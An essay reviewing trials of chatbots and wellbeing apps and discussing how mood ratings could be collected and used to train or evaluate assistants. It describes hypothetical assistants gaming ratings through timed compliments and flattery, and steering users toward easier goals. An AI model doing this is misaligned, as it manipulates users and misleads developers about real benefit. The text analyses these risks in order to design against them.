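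The University of British Columbia's release *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a study in which 296 first-semester students spent two weeks either chatting daily with a supportive chatbot called Sam, texting another first-year student they didn't know, or writing one-sentence journal entries. Students reported less negative mood after chatting with Sam than after writing in the journal, but Sam was no better than the journal at reducing loneliness. Only those who texted another student were less lonely at the end, by about 9% according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*.

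Sam, the chatbot, may have reduced negative mood without being able to reduce loneliness. The other student may also have become a friend, which Sam could not. Students who had texted a person were the most likely to carry on after the study ended, so in this case the activity students most wanted to continue was also the one that helped them most.

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 981 ChatGPT users to use text or one of two chatbot voices for four weeks, and to discuss personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. With time spent chatting held equal, people given personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those who chose their own, but less emotionally dependent on the chatbot. Loneliness fell slightly across the whole sample, but the trial had no group without a chatbot, so the season or the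 holidays could explain the fall, as Fang and colleagues acknowledge.

In *Tailored to you*, a five-day Google DeepMind study by Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), 992 people discussed relationships every day with an assistant that had access to their earlier conversations, their survey answers, or neither. People's views of how competent, useful and close the assistant was changed mainly with repeated use, whichever version they had. But everyone used an assistant, so the researchers can't separate the effect of the conversations from the effect of answering the same questions every day. They also excluded anyone who missed a session, which may have removed people who disliked the experience. The study is better evidence that personalisation makes little difference to these views than that repeated use improves them.

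### Two apps with better results

The most favourable trials tested apps that teach people ways to look after themselves. Flourish is a phone app in which a chatbot called Sunnie asks users how they feel and suggests activities such as a walk or a compliment to a friend. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 486 American students either to get the app for six weeks or to wait for it. They asked the students who got it to use it at least twice a week.

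Students with the app reported more positive feelings than the control group, by 0.23 standard deviations after four weeks and 0.33 after six. This gap grew, whereas the mood benefit in Kirk and colleagues' trial seemed to fade. Students with the app also fared better over time on loneliness, belonging, resilience, mindfulness and a broad measure of flourishing. The groups did not differ in negative feelings, depression, anxiety or stress.

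The results need confirmation. The p-values for positive feelings and the five other benefits all lie between 0.02 and 0.05, so small changes in the analysis could make several of them non-significant. Two of the researchers work for the company behind Flourish and sit on its board, and a third advises it and owns shares. The students also knew whether they had the app, so those who had it may have reported benefits because they expected to feel better. But that expectation would probably have led them to report less stress too, and they did not report less stress.

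The largest benefits come from a trial in Mexico of 1,964 women with mild to severe distress, reported in *The Well-Being Effects of Digital Mental Health Care* (Angelucci, Fábregas and Vazquez, 2026). Half received free access to Mindsurf, an app with a mood diary, exercises and an AI chatbot trained in cognitive behavioural therapy, which helps people question harmful thoughts and take up helpful activities. The other half got access after six months.

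The app group's mental health was about 0.30 standard deviations better than the other group's after one and two months, and 0.25 better after six. Averaged over the three surveys, 50% of women with the app had at least moderate symptoms of depression, compared with 62% of the other women. Economists and mental health experts had forecast less than half this benefit.

The gains did not depend on continued use. In the first week, 82% of the women with access used the app, but by the end of six months only about 10% did. Extending access from three months to six increased use by 39% without any further benefit. Angelucci and colleagues suggest that the women had learned habits, such as better sleep routines, that they kept up without the app. A company that rewarded its assistant for frequent use would miss benefits that last after people stop using it.

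The researchers also measured mood by sending each woman a weekly message asking her to choose a happy, neutral or sad face. In the first week, the share of happy faces was 10 percentage points higher in the app group, and the gap peaked at about 20 points in weeks four to six. It then narrowed but did not close.

The size of this gap is uncertain because the share of unanswered requests was 9 percentage points higher in the app group. We can allow for this by dropping enough answers from the control group to equalise the response rates, once by removing the happiest answers and once by removing the unhappiest. If 40% of the control group's answers were happy and the app group's lead was 20 points, the adjusted lead could be anywhere from about 15 points (removing the unhappiest) to 27 points (removing the happiest). The uneven response could exaggerate the benefit but is unlikely to have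 created it.

These women also knew whether they had the app, so they may have reported what the researchers hoped to hear. Angelucci and colleagues tested for this. Telling a random subset of participants the study's main hypothesis did not increase the effects, and the effects were no larger among women prone to giving socially desirable answers. Women with the app also missed about 16% fewer days of work, although this too was self-reported. These checks make politeness an unlikely explanation. They do less to rule out scale recalibration, which this kind of treatment could cause.

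### What the comparison groups reveal

| Trial | Comparison | Feeling during the trial | Later outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kirk and colleagues | Warm or cold version | Better after talks with the warm version | No discernible difference in emotional or social health |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Sycophantic or neutral assistant | Better after talks with the sycophantic one | Lower satisfaction with social contacts |
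| Luettgau and colleagues | Advice or talk about hobbies | Worse straight after advice | No detectable difference |
| UBC | Chatbot or journal | Less negative mood after the chatbot | No difference in loneliness |
| Cachia and colleagues | App or waiting | More positive feelings | Better on several wellbeing measures, not on symptoms |
| Angelucci and colleagues | App or waiting | More happy faces | Better mental health after six months |

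The trials with the best later outcomes compared people given an app with people on a waiting list. The difference between those groups includes every effect of getting the app, such as the pleasure of being chosen, the hope of improvement and the reminder to look after oneself. People on a waiting list may also put off seeking other help, which makes the app look better. In the first three comparisons in the table, both groups had an assistant, so their hopes of improvement were probably more equal. These comparisons test which kind of assistant is better, which is also what an assistant has to learn when it chooses between two styles.

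The apps also had a different purpose, which was to teach people things to do when they weren't using their phones, whereas Kirk and colleagues varied only how a model related to its users. This difference alone makes a larger benefit from the apps plausible.

Studies without a comparison group provide weaker evidence. Quan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support*, followed 19 people who used a supportive chatbot for two weeks. Their mood was better after guided conversations than before. But people could start a conversation whenever something had happened, presumably often something upsetting, and many would have felt better half an hour later anyway.

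### When can a mood rating stand in for later wellbeing?

In medicine, a surrogate is an early measurement that stands in for a later outcome. A good surrogate saves years of waiting, but patients can die when doctors rely on a bad one. After a heart attack, patients with certain irregular heartbeats are more likely to die, so doctors used to prescribe drugs to suppress these heartbeats. When a large American trial in the late 1980s compared two such drugs with a placebo, more patients died on the drugs, even though the drugs did suppress the irregular beats.

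An assistant could raise a user's mood ratings without making her more satisfied with her life. People in good moods tend to be more satisfied with their lives, partly because sleep, health, money and friends improve both. An assistant that cheers her up with jokes changes none of those.

Correlations among users can also make an assistant look harmful. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) resurveyed 439 users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, about a year after a first survey. Those who kept up intensive use had lower wellbeing and spent less time with other people. Fang and colleagues likewise found that people who chatted longer each day were lonelier. The chatbots may have displaced friends, but people losing friends may also have turned to the chatbots. Only 37% of Zhang and colleagues' original sample answered the second survey,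 which makes the cause even harder to establish.

For a surrogate, developers need a relationship between effects:

effect on later wellbeing = c + k × effect on momentary ratings + remainder

Each tested change to an assistant provides one pair of effects, one on momentary ratings and one on wellbeing weeks later. Ratings are a good surrogate if the slope k is clearly positive and both the intercept c and the residuals are small. A single trial comparing two styles can't show this, because any number of lines pass through one point. Two points determine a line, but testing its fit requires at least a third.

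The next table gives invented effects for five assistants, each compared with the same neutral one.

| What the assistant does | Effect on mood rating | Effect on wellbeing after six months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flatters | +4 | −1 |
| Tells jokes | +3 | 0 |
| Encourages exercise | +2 | +2 |
| Teaches sleep routines | +1 | +3 |
| Helps with hard conversations | −2 | +2 |

Among the users of each assistant, those with better moods may well have higher wellbeing six months later. This correlation between mood and later wellbeing stays the same if flattery adds 4 points to everyone's mood and takes 1 point from everyone's later wellbeing. But across the five assistants, the effect on mood and the effect on later wellbeing have a correlation of −0.7. A developer who chose the assistant with the highest mood ratings would choose the flattering one, which is the only one that lowers later wellbeing.

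The real trials can't be used to estimate k because they measured different things over different periods. Four of them asked people how they felt straight after a conversation. In three of these, the differences in mood were not followed by any detectable difference later, and in the trial of sycophancy the later difference went the other way. This suggests that a developer shouldn't rely on mood straight after a conversation as a guide to later effects, although small lasting benefits could have gone undetected in all four trials.

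The Mexican trial gives some reason to expect more from ratings taken outside conversations. Its weekly mood question wasn't tied to any conversation, and by the later months most women were no longer using the app. Their happier answers therefore probably reflected their ordinary lives, and their mental health improved as well. Both measures rose early and stayed above the control group's, although the lead in mood shrank more clearly than the benefit for depression and anxiety. But the trial compared only one app with a waiting list, so it provides a single point for the equation and can't show that ratings would correctly rank two assistants that both seem to help.

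Quan and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 32 randomised trials that found short-term reductions in depressive and anxiety symptoms but no significant long-term effects. Most of the trials followed people for eight weeks or less, so the benefits may have faded, or there may have been too little long-term data to detect them.

A large company could run the missing test by giving people different versions of an assistant, collecting randomly timed mood ratings in the first weeks, and measuring wellbeing six months later. To detect effects of 0.05 standard deviations on later wellbeing, it would need about 2,260 people per version, or roughly 25,000 for ten versions and a neutral one, assuming people's scores before and after the trial correlated at 0.8. The ten versions would have to differ in how they might help or harm people, because testing ten levels of warmth would reveal little about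 an assistant that teaches people to sleep better.

Even a good result would apply only to assistants that behave like the versions tested. Training on the ratings keeps changing the assistant's behaviour, so the company would have to repeat the six-month measurement with the trained assistant.

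## How can ratings be collected and used with less error?

Developers can't observe a user's feelings, but they can remove some of the errors in the ratings by choosing better who asks for them, when, and how the assistant's behaviour varies between ratings. Developers also decide how the ratings are used, and errors matter much less in some uses than in others.

### Keeping the assistant away from the ratings

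Random timing stops an assistant from raising a rating by complimenting the user just before the request, provided that it can't predict when the request will come. In the running example, the phone sends one request in each three-hour block. If the user mentions at 8:15 that she has just given a rating, the assistant could infer that the next request won't come before 11:00.

A separate program could instead give every five-minute interval the same 1 in 36 chance of a request. Requests would still average one per block, but earlier requests would not help predict the next one. Coverage would be less even, because about 36% of blocks would have no request. The program would also have to keep requests and answers out of the conversation history that the assistant reads. Even then, random timing would not remove errors that last all day, such as those caused by lower standards.

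Some health apps instead have one program give the help, choose the timing and collect the ratings. The coaching chatbot in *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026), for example, asks people to rate their stress from 0 to 5 at the end of certain sessions. If the rating is above 2, it offers a short exercise, asks them to rate from 1 to 10 how well the exercise worked, and uses that rating to choose later exercises.

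People may be too polite to give a low rating to a program that helped them. In a laboratory experiment, people judged a computer's performance more favourably when they answered the questions on that computer than when they answered on a second computer or on paper. In *The Media Equation Does Not Always Apply*, 25 people who tried out handheld computers or a smartphone did the reverse, listing fewer likes and more dislikes when the device was present. Both experiments asked people about a device rather than their own mood, so they do not show how much, if at all, politeness would affect ratings on a wellbeing slider.

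Collecting the ratings in a separate app with its own name is still an easy precaution. In an earlier example, the frank style made the user feel 3 points better, while the warm style raised her reported rating by 5 points without making her feel better, so the warm style scored 2 points higher. If a separate app cut those 5 points to 2, the frank style would score 1 point higher. But an honest company would have to tell her what the ratings are for, and she might then use them to steer the assistant, for instance by giving a low rating after advice she disliked.

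### Letting the ratings settle

A run-in period is a stretch at the start when users give ratings that don't count. A few practice answers may be enough to remove initial elevation, but mood ratings can drift for longer. *The effect of cognitive behavioral therapy text messages on mood* (Arévalo Avalos, Xu and colleagues, 2024) analysed two early trials of the StayWell text messages, with 303 and 266 adults. In the first, the average mood rating rose from 6.24 to 6.58 on a 1–9 scale (about 4 points on a 0–100 scale) over three weeks and then levelled off. In the second, the rise lasted about two weeks. The type of message made no detectable difference in either trial, even though the second included days without any message.

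If a company had launched an assistant on the first day of either trial, it could have credited the assistant with the whole rise. A three-week run-in would keep most of the rise out of the later ratings, whatever caused it. At four answers a day, the run-in would use 84 ratings, about 5% of the 1,626 that the earlier comparison of two styles required.

A run-in can also give a misleading baseline. In *Assessing Real-Time Moderation for Developing Adaptive Mobile Health Interventions for Medical Interns* (NeCamp, Sen and colleagues, 2020), new doctors could begin rating their mood up to three months before a trial of supportive phone notifications. The notifications started on 30 June and the doctors' hospital duties started the next day, so their earlier ratings described a much easier period.

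A company can test whether drift continues after the run-in by randomly picking some users to start rating a few months after the others. These staggered starts can't show whether rating changed people's feelings or only their answers.

### Randomising the assistant's behaviour again and again

Run-ins and staggered starts deal with the history of the ratings, but to find out what the assistant contributes, developers also need to vary its behaviour at random. *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions* (Qian, Walton and colleagues, 2021) describes a design in which researchers randomise the same person hundreds or even thousands of times, each time at a decision point, a moment when the system could act in more than one way. The researchers then measure a short-term outcome that they expect to lead to a long-term one.

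HeartSteps was a 42-day trial of an app for people who sat too much. Five times a day, the app suggested either a short walk or a brief break from sitting, each with a probability of 0.3, and otherwise did nothing. A wristband counted the person's steps over the next 30 minutes. Chance alone decided whether a suggestion came, so a consistent difference in steps between moments with and without one must be an effect of the suggestions. The app never sent a suggestion when its sensors indicated that the person might be driving. An assistant would need similar exceptions, because developers should not randomise how it answers a user in a crisis. The results would then apply only to the moments that were randomised.

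The options don't need equal probabilities, but developers have to record the probabilities and use them in the analysis. Suppose a user's ratings average 66 in the evening and 58 in the morning under either style, and the assistant is warm in 80% of evening blocks and 20% of morning blocks. With equal numbers of evening and morning blocks, the ratings average 64.4 under the warm style and 59.6 under the frank one, a 4.8-point difference caused entirely by time of day. If developers divide each rating's weight by the probability of the style used in that block, both averages become 62.

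Figueroa, Xu and colleagues (2026) applied this design to mood in *Personalizing digital mental health*, using the 373 people in the later StayWell trial who received messages at random. Compared with no message, none of the six kinds of advice raised the average rating by more than 0.06 on the 1-to-9 scale. The confidence intervals exclude average benefits above about 2 points on a 0-to-100 scale.

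This helps explain why the learning algorithm in the same trial showed no clear advantage over random messages. If the options have similar effects on average, an algorithm gains little by choosing well, unless the best option differs a lot from person to person. Two kinds of advice seemed to help people in poor or fair health when the advice arrived in the morning, but the researchers tested many combinations, so this result needs confirming.

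Researchers have also begun to apply the design to AI systems, as in *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills* (2026). *Micro-randomized Trials with Categorical Treatments and Binary Proximal Outcome* (2026) explains that the measured effect depends on the trial's own randomisation probabilities. This limit matters especially for an assistant, because a frank reply may be refreshing to someone who gets reassurance four times out of five but tiring to someone who gets only frank replies. Developers can learn from the trial whether to use frankness somewhat more often than they did, but not what would happen if they always used it.

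Short-term gains may also not lead to long-term ones. Qian and colleagues give the example of a person who walks after a suggestion and then walks less for the rest of the day. To study strategies that last for months, researchers can randomise each person once at the start, and they can combine this with repeated randomisation. Researchers did both in BariFit, a 120-day programme for people who had had weight-loss surgery. They randomised each person once to a plan with or without occasional days free of a step goal, and randomised activity suggestions five times a day. A company could similarly assign half its users to a mostly warm assistant and half to a mostly frank one, while varying the style from block to block within each group.

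Randomisation doesn't protect against bias from people not answering after the assistant has acted. *Missing data in microrandomized trials* (Zhang, Dziak and colleagues, 2025) describes a ten-day trial of phone messages for people trying to stop smoking, in which 35% of the main outcome reports were missing. If stressed people neither follow the advice nor answer the questions, the remaining answers will exaggerate how well the advice works. The messages a system sends can also affect how often people answer. In Arévalo Avalos and colleagues' 2025 report on StayWell, people who received only the mood question answered it 81% of the time, compared with 74% for those who also got messages chosen by the algorithm.

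### More questions and more people

Asking users about several feelings, in rotation if necessary, makes the result depend less on how they understand any one word, but it doesn't prevent a reporting shift.

An occasional calibration question might reveal a shift in how a user applies the rating scale. The app could describe an imaginary person who has slept badly and missed a train, and ask the user to rate how that person feels. If the user answers 40 in March and 46 in June, her use of the scale may have shifted by 6 points. But she may also have become more optimistic about missed trains, or remembered her earlier answer and tried to improve on it. Developers should therefore treat a large change in these answers as a reason to distrust the trend in her own ratings, and not just subtract the change from them.

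In a related correction, the "then-test", people re-rate at the end of a study how they felt at the beginning, so that both ratings use the same standard. Stone and colleagues (2026) note that this did not reduce bias, and in the randomised study they cite, the extra questions changed people's other answers. The method also relies on memory, which brings back recall bias.

Noise is easier to deal with, because developers can combine many users' ratings. In partial pooling, the estimate for one person is a weighted average:

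estimate for this user = w × difference in her own ratings + (1 − w) × average difference among all users

w = variance of true effects among users / (variance of true effects among users + error variance of her own difference)

Suppose the warm style raises ratings by 2 points on average across all users, but this user has rated the frank style 4 points higher on average. The true effect varies among users with a standard deviation of 3 points, and the noise in a single rating has the usual standard deviation of 18. After about a week, with 15 ratings for each style, the weight w on this user's own ratings is 0.17, and the estimate still puts the warm style 1.0 points ahead. After a month, with 60 ratings for each, w is 0.45 and the estimate puts the frank style 0.7 points ahead.

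If she does feel better with frankness, pooling has led the assistant to use the wrong style with her for a few weeks. But after one week the difference in her own ratings has a typical error of 6.6 points, so an assistant that ignored other users would be close to guessing. The main StayWell algorithm learned from each person separately, and its designers now suggest that a group model might have done better. *Structured Exploration vs. Generative Flexibility* (2026) describes a 28-day study in which algorithms learned from all participants together, because each provided so little data.

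Pooling ratings across users doesn't reduce reporting shifts. If warmth makes most users rate more generously, pooling will pass that error on to users who don't share it.

### Four uses of the same ratings

Training an assistant to maximise the ratings requires the most accurate ratings, because the assistant learns from every systematic error. In the unpaid loan example, the warm talk scored 14 points higher than the frank one at the time, although the frank one was better over two weeks. Random timing and separate apps don't change that result, because the user really did feel that much better at first after the warm talk.

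The company could instead leave the ratings out of training and use a fall in them as a warning. An alarm could go off whenever a user's weekly average drops 9 points below her usual level, and someone would then check what has changed. With 28 answers a week and the earlier assumptions about noise, the alarm would go off falsely a little more than once a year for each user. It would detect a real fall of 15 points in about 90% of weeks, but a fall of 5 points in only about 19%.

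Her average for the week would hardly change after the frank talk about the loan, because the small daily benefits would make up for one miserable afternoon. So the talk wouldn't set off the alarm and count against the frank style. Flattery that keeps her ratings high would never set it off either.

NeCamp and colleagues' trial gives some support for acting on low ratings. Each week, they randomly assigned 1,565 medical interns to receive notifications about mood, activity or sleep, or to receive none. The notifications seemed to improve mood after a bad week and lower it after a good one. Natural recovery can't explain this, because they compared these results with those from other interns and other weeks without notifications. But the effect depended only slightly on the previous week's mood, improving by 0.052 points for each point lower that mood had been. A company that used low ratings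 as alarms would also have to avoid rewarding the assistant for triggering fewer of them, since that would make the ratings a training target again.

Combining ratings with delayed outcomes could correct the lesson from the loan example. Suppose that two weeks later the company asks the user how glad she is about how she handled the loan, and she answers 75 after the frank advice but would have answered 50 after the warm advice. The frank style then scores 25 points higher on the later question, after scoring 14 points lower on the earlier one. It scores higher overall if the later answer gets more than about 36% of the weight. The data don't determine the weight, so developers would have to decide how much an unpleasant afternoon matters compared with a friendship.

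The safest approach is to use the ratings only for evaluation. *Tailored Behavior-Change Messaging for Physical Activity* (2025) describes a study of five systems for writing motivational messages. Participants rated their mood from 1 to 100 every day, but none of the systems used these ratings to choose or write messages. In the running example, developers could train both styles on another signal and later use ratings from randomly assigned blocks to see which style left the user feeling better. They would learn more slowly, but the assistant could not have adapted to the slider.

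### Why the training measure can't check the result

A company that has trained an assistant on ratings will want to know whether users feel better. Collecting more of the same ratings, even from new users, detects only some of the ways training can go wrong, as the earlier example of picking the best of ten styles shows.

| What misled the choice | Lead in the original ratings | Lead in fresh ratings | Lead in a measure with unrelated errors |
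| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Noise, 40 ratings per style | 5.4 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Reporting shifts | 5.5 | 5.5 | 1.7 |

An assistant's style can score well by chance, for example because some of the users who rated it had just had good news from a hospital. Collecting new ratings reveals this, because the same luck is unlikely to recur. New ratings don't reveal a reporting shift, in which users rate a style more generously without feeling better, because new users have the same reason to be generous. An independent check therefore needs a measure whose errors have different causes, such as recorded sleep or days off work.

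Evaluation can gradually turn into training. If a company tests ten versions every month, releases the one with the highest ratings and builds the next ten from it, it is selecting for the ratings even though it never uses them as a reward in training. To evaluate the versions independently, it would need another measure that plays no part in these choices.

### A mode for long-term wellbeing

Anderson and colleagues propose that providers offer at least one opt-in mode trained and evaluated for long-term wellbeing. Users would choose whether the assistant acts as a "concierge" that does what they ask, a "collaborator" that thinks a problem through with them, or a "coach" that challenges them. When the assistant pushes back, it would briefly explain why, and the user could overrule it.

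Users who opt in would answer follow-up questions days or weeks after a conversation, such as whether they regret a decision or have made progress towards a goal. Developers would first use the answers for evaluation and train on them only after validating them. Anderson and colleagues also suggest using established questionnaires, such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale, in studies.

Follow-ups are too rare to show which of an assistant's many replies helped. Of three proposed remedies, the least demanding is to score each reply for features that psychologists associate with wellbeing, such as inviting the user to see another person's side. Researchers would first have to show that these features lead to better outcomes. A more demanding remedy is to use a model that predicts a conversation's eventual outcome from part of it. The most demanding is to compare whole series of conversations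 by how they turned out.

Suppose such a model predicts, at the start of the conversation about the loan, that the user will later give a follow-up score of 50. After the assistant's first reply the prediction rises to 58, and after a clumsy second reply it falls to 55, so the replies earn +8 and −3. Two weeks later she gives a score of 70, and a final correction adds 15. The total is 20, the difference between her actual score and the starting prediction. Errors in the predictions in between don't affect this total, so they can't change which conversation earns the most.

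That protection depends on the user's actual answer. If the user never replies, the total is the last prediction minus the first, and the assistant can raise it by writing whatever the model associates with good outcomes. Anderson and colleagues say that this technique helps to assign credit but doesn't determine what the goal should be. The more follow-ups go unanswered, the more the assistant is trained to raise the model's predictions rather than users' actual ratings.

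Delayed questions also introduce errors that momentary ratings avoid. People answer from memory and from beliefs about themselves, and their standards can change over several weeks. Whether they answer at all may also depend more on how satisfied they are. If half the users are satisfied with a decision, and 60% of the satisfied users but only 30% of the dissatisfied ones answer the follow-up, two thirds of the answers will be favourable.

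Regret is also an imperfect measure, because a person can regret a sensible decision that turned out badly, and an assistant could reduce her regret by persuading her that she had no choice. A user can also report more progress because she has scaled back her goal. Recording the goal in her own words at the start would show that it had changed, though she may have had good reasons to change it.

### Objections to the proposal

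Anderson and colleagues discuss the view that ordinary preference training is the right default because most people find the resulting assistants useful and agreeable. They reply that the default can stay, since the new mode is optional. Making the mode optional avoids forcing a stern assistant on everyone, but it also limits how much good the mode can do, because the people who most need to hear an unwelcome opinion may never switch it on. In one of Ibrahim and colleagues' experiments, most participants preferred the flattering style.

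Critics also say that long-term outcomes are too noisy to measure, and that following people up could lead to surveillance. Anderson and colleagues accept that this is difficult and ask for data collection to be voluntary and minimal. They add that companies already optimise for engagement, which can affect people's lives without anyone checking the effects. This is a good reason to measure outcomes but only weakly supports training on them, because a measure that is better than engagement may still be too poor to maximise.

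The cost of collecting ratings and the loss of privacy both depend on how the ratings are used. A large company could afford to compare two styles by asking many users once each, and would need to store only each person's version and answer. Building a model that predicts outcomes from partial conversations requires the conversations, linked to later answers about how the person's life went. Figueroa and colleagues warn that users may refuse to share even the health information that would help to choose better text messages. Those who agree may differ from those who refuse, so protecting privacy through consent can make the data less representative.

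The paternalism objection is harder to answer. Someone who wants comfort after a bad day may not want a company to decide that less regret next month matters more. Anderson and colleagues rely on choice, stated reasons and the right to overrule the assistant, but admit that labels and default settings can still steer people. A user who chooses a "coach" also hasn't chosen how the company measures success. The company could let each user name the outcome she cares about, but the assistant might then gradually talk her into a goal that is easier to reach, which she didn't agree to when she chose the mode.

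The last objection is that better product design would be enough without new training. A company could add a coach button and written instructions to an existing model much faster than it could retrain the model. Anderson and colleagues expect a model trained for approval to keep tending to depart from such instructions, though they have not tested this. But steering vectors like those in Kirk and colleagues' trial maintain a style better than written instructions do, and they need no training on users' ratings. Developers could therefore build a frank assistant without training on ratings and use follow-ups only to find out whether it helps.

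### Inferring mood instead of asking

Some developers choose not to ask for ratings at all. *Practical considerations when designing an online learning algorithm* (Gonzalez, Abbott and colleagues, 2025) describes an app that helps people with high blood pressure eat less salt. The team considered using momentary self-reports for the reward but rejected them as too burdensome, too often missing and possibly inaccurate. Instead, the algorithm received a reward when someone opened the app within 30 minutes of arriving at a shop or restaurant.

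This signal requires no effort from the user, but its meaning can change. Gonzalez and colleagues point out that people who have learned to choose low-salt food may stop opening the app, so the reward may fall just when the programme has succeeded. The same could happen to an assistant whose users learn to manage without it.

An assistant might infer mood itself from messages, movement or sleep. *PULSE* (2026) describes a system that uses such passively collected data to offer emotional support to cancer survivors. Simple methods of reading text can do very badly. In the main StayWell trial, a program searched replies for words such as "kill" and "die", and 19 of its 20 alerts to staff were false because it found "kill" in "skills" and "die" in "San Diego". A current language model wouldn't make those mistakes, but recognising a dangerous message is much easier than telling a mood rating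 of 60 from one of 63.

Sensor data also have gaps. In the smoking trial that Zhang and colleagues describe, the phone gave incomplete information on 42% of occasions about two simple facts, whether the person was driving and whether the phone was in privacy mode.

A deeper problem is that developers usually train mood-reading models on self-reports, which contain errors. If 27% of the variance in single ratings is error, even a perfect reading of a user's feelings would correlate with her ratings at only 0.85, and a model that matched the ratings more closely would have learned some of their errors. For instance, if users rate generously after a kind conversation, the model will learn to treat kind conversations as signs of happiness.

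A model can also score high on accuracy without detecting changes in mood. In de Vries and Bartels's study, a model that always predicted each person's own average would produce predictions that correlate at about 0.73 with the individual scores for positive feelings, yet it would miss every change in a person's mood. Developers should therefore report separately how well a model predicts one person's ups and downs.

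Inferred mood could still help developers correct for missing ratings. Using it as a reward is riskier because the assistant influences the messages from which the model infers mood. If an assistant ended each conversation by asking what had gone well that day, users would write more cheerful sentences, and the model might score the day as better.
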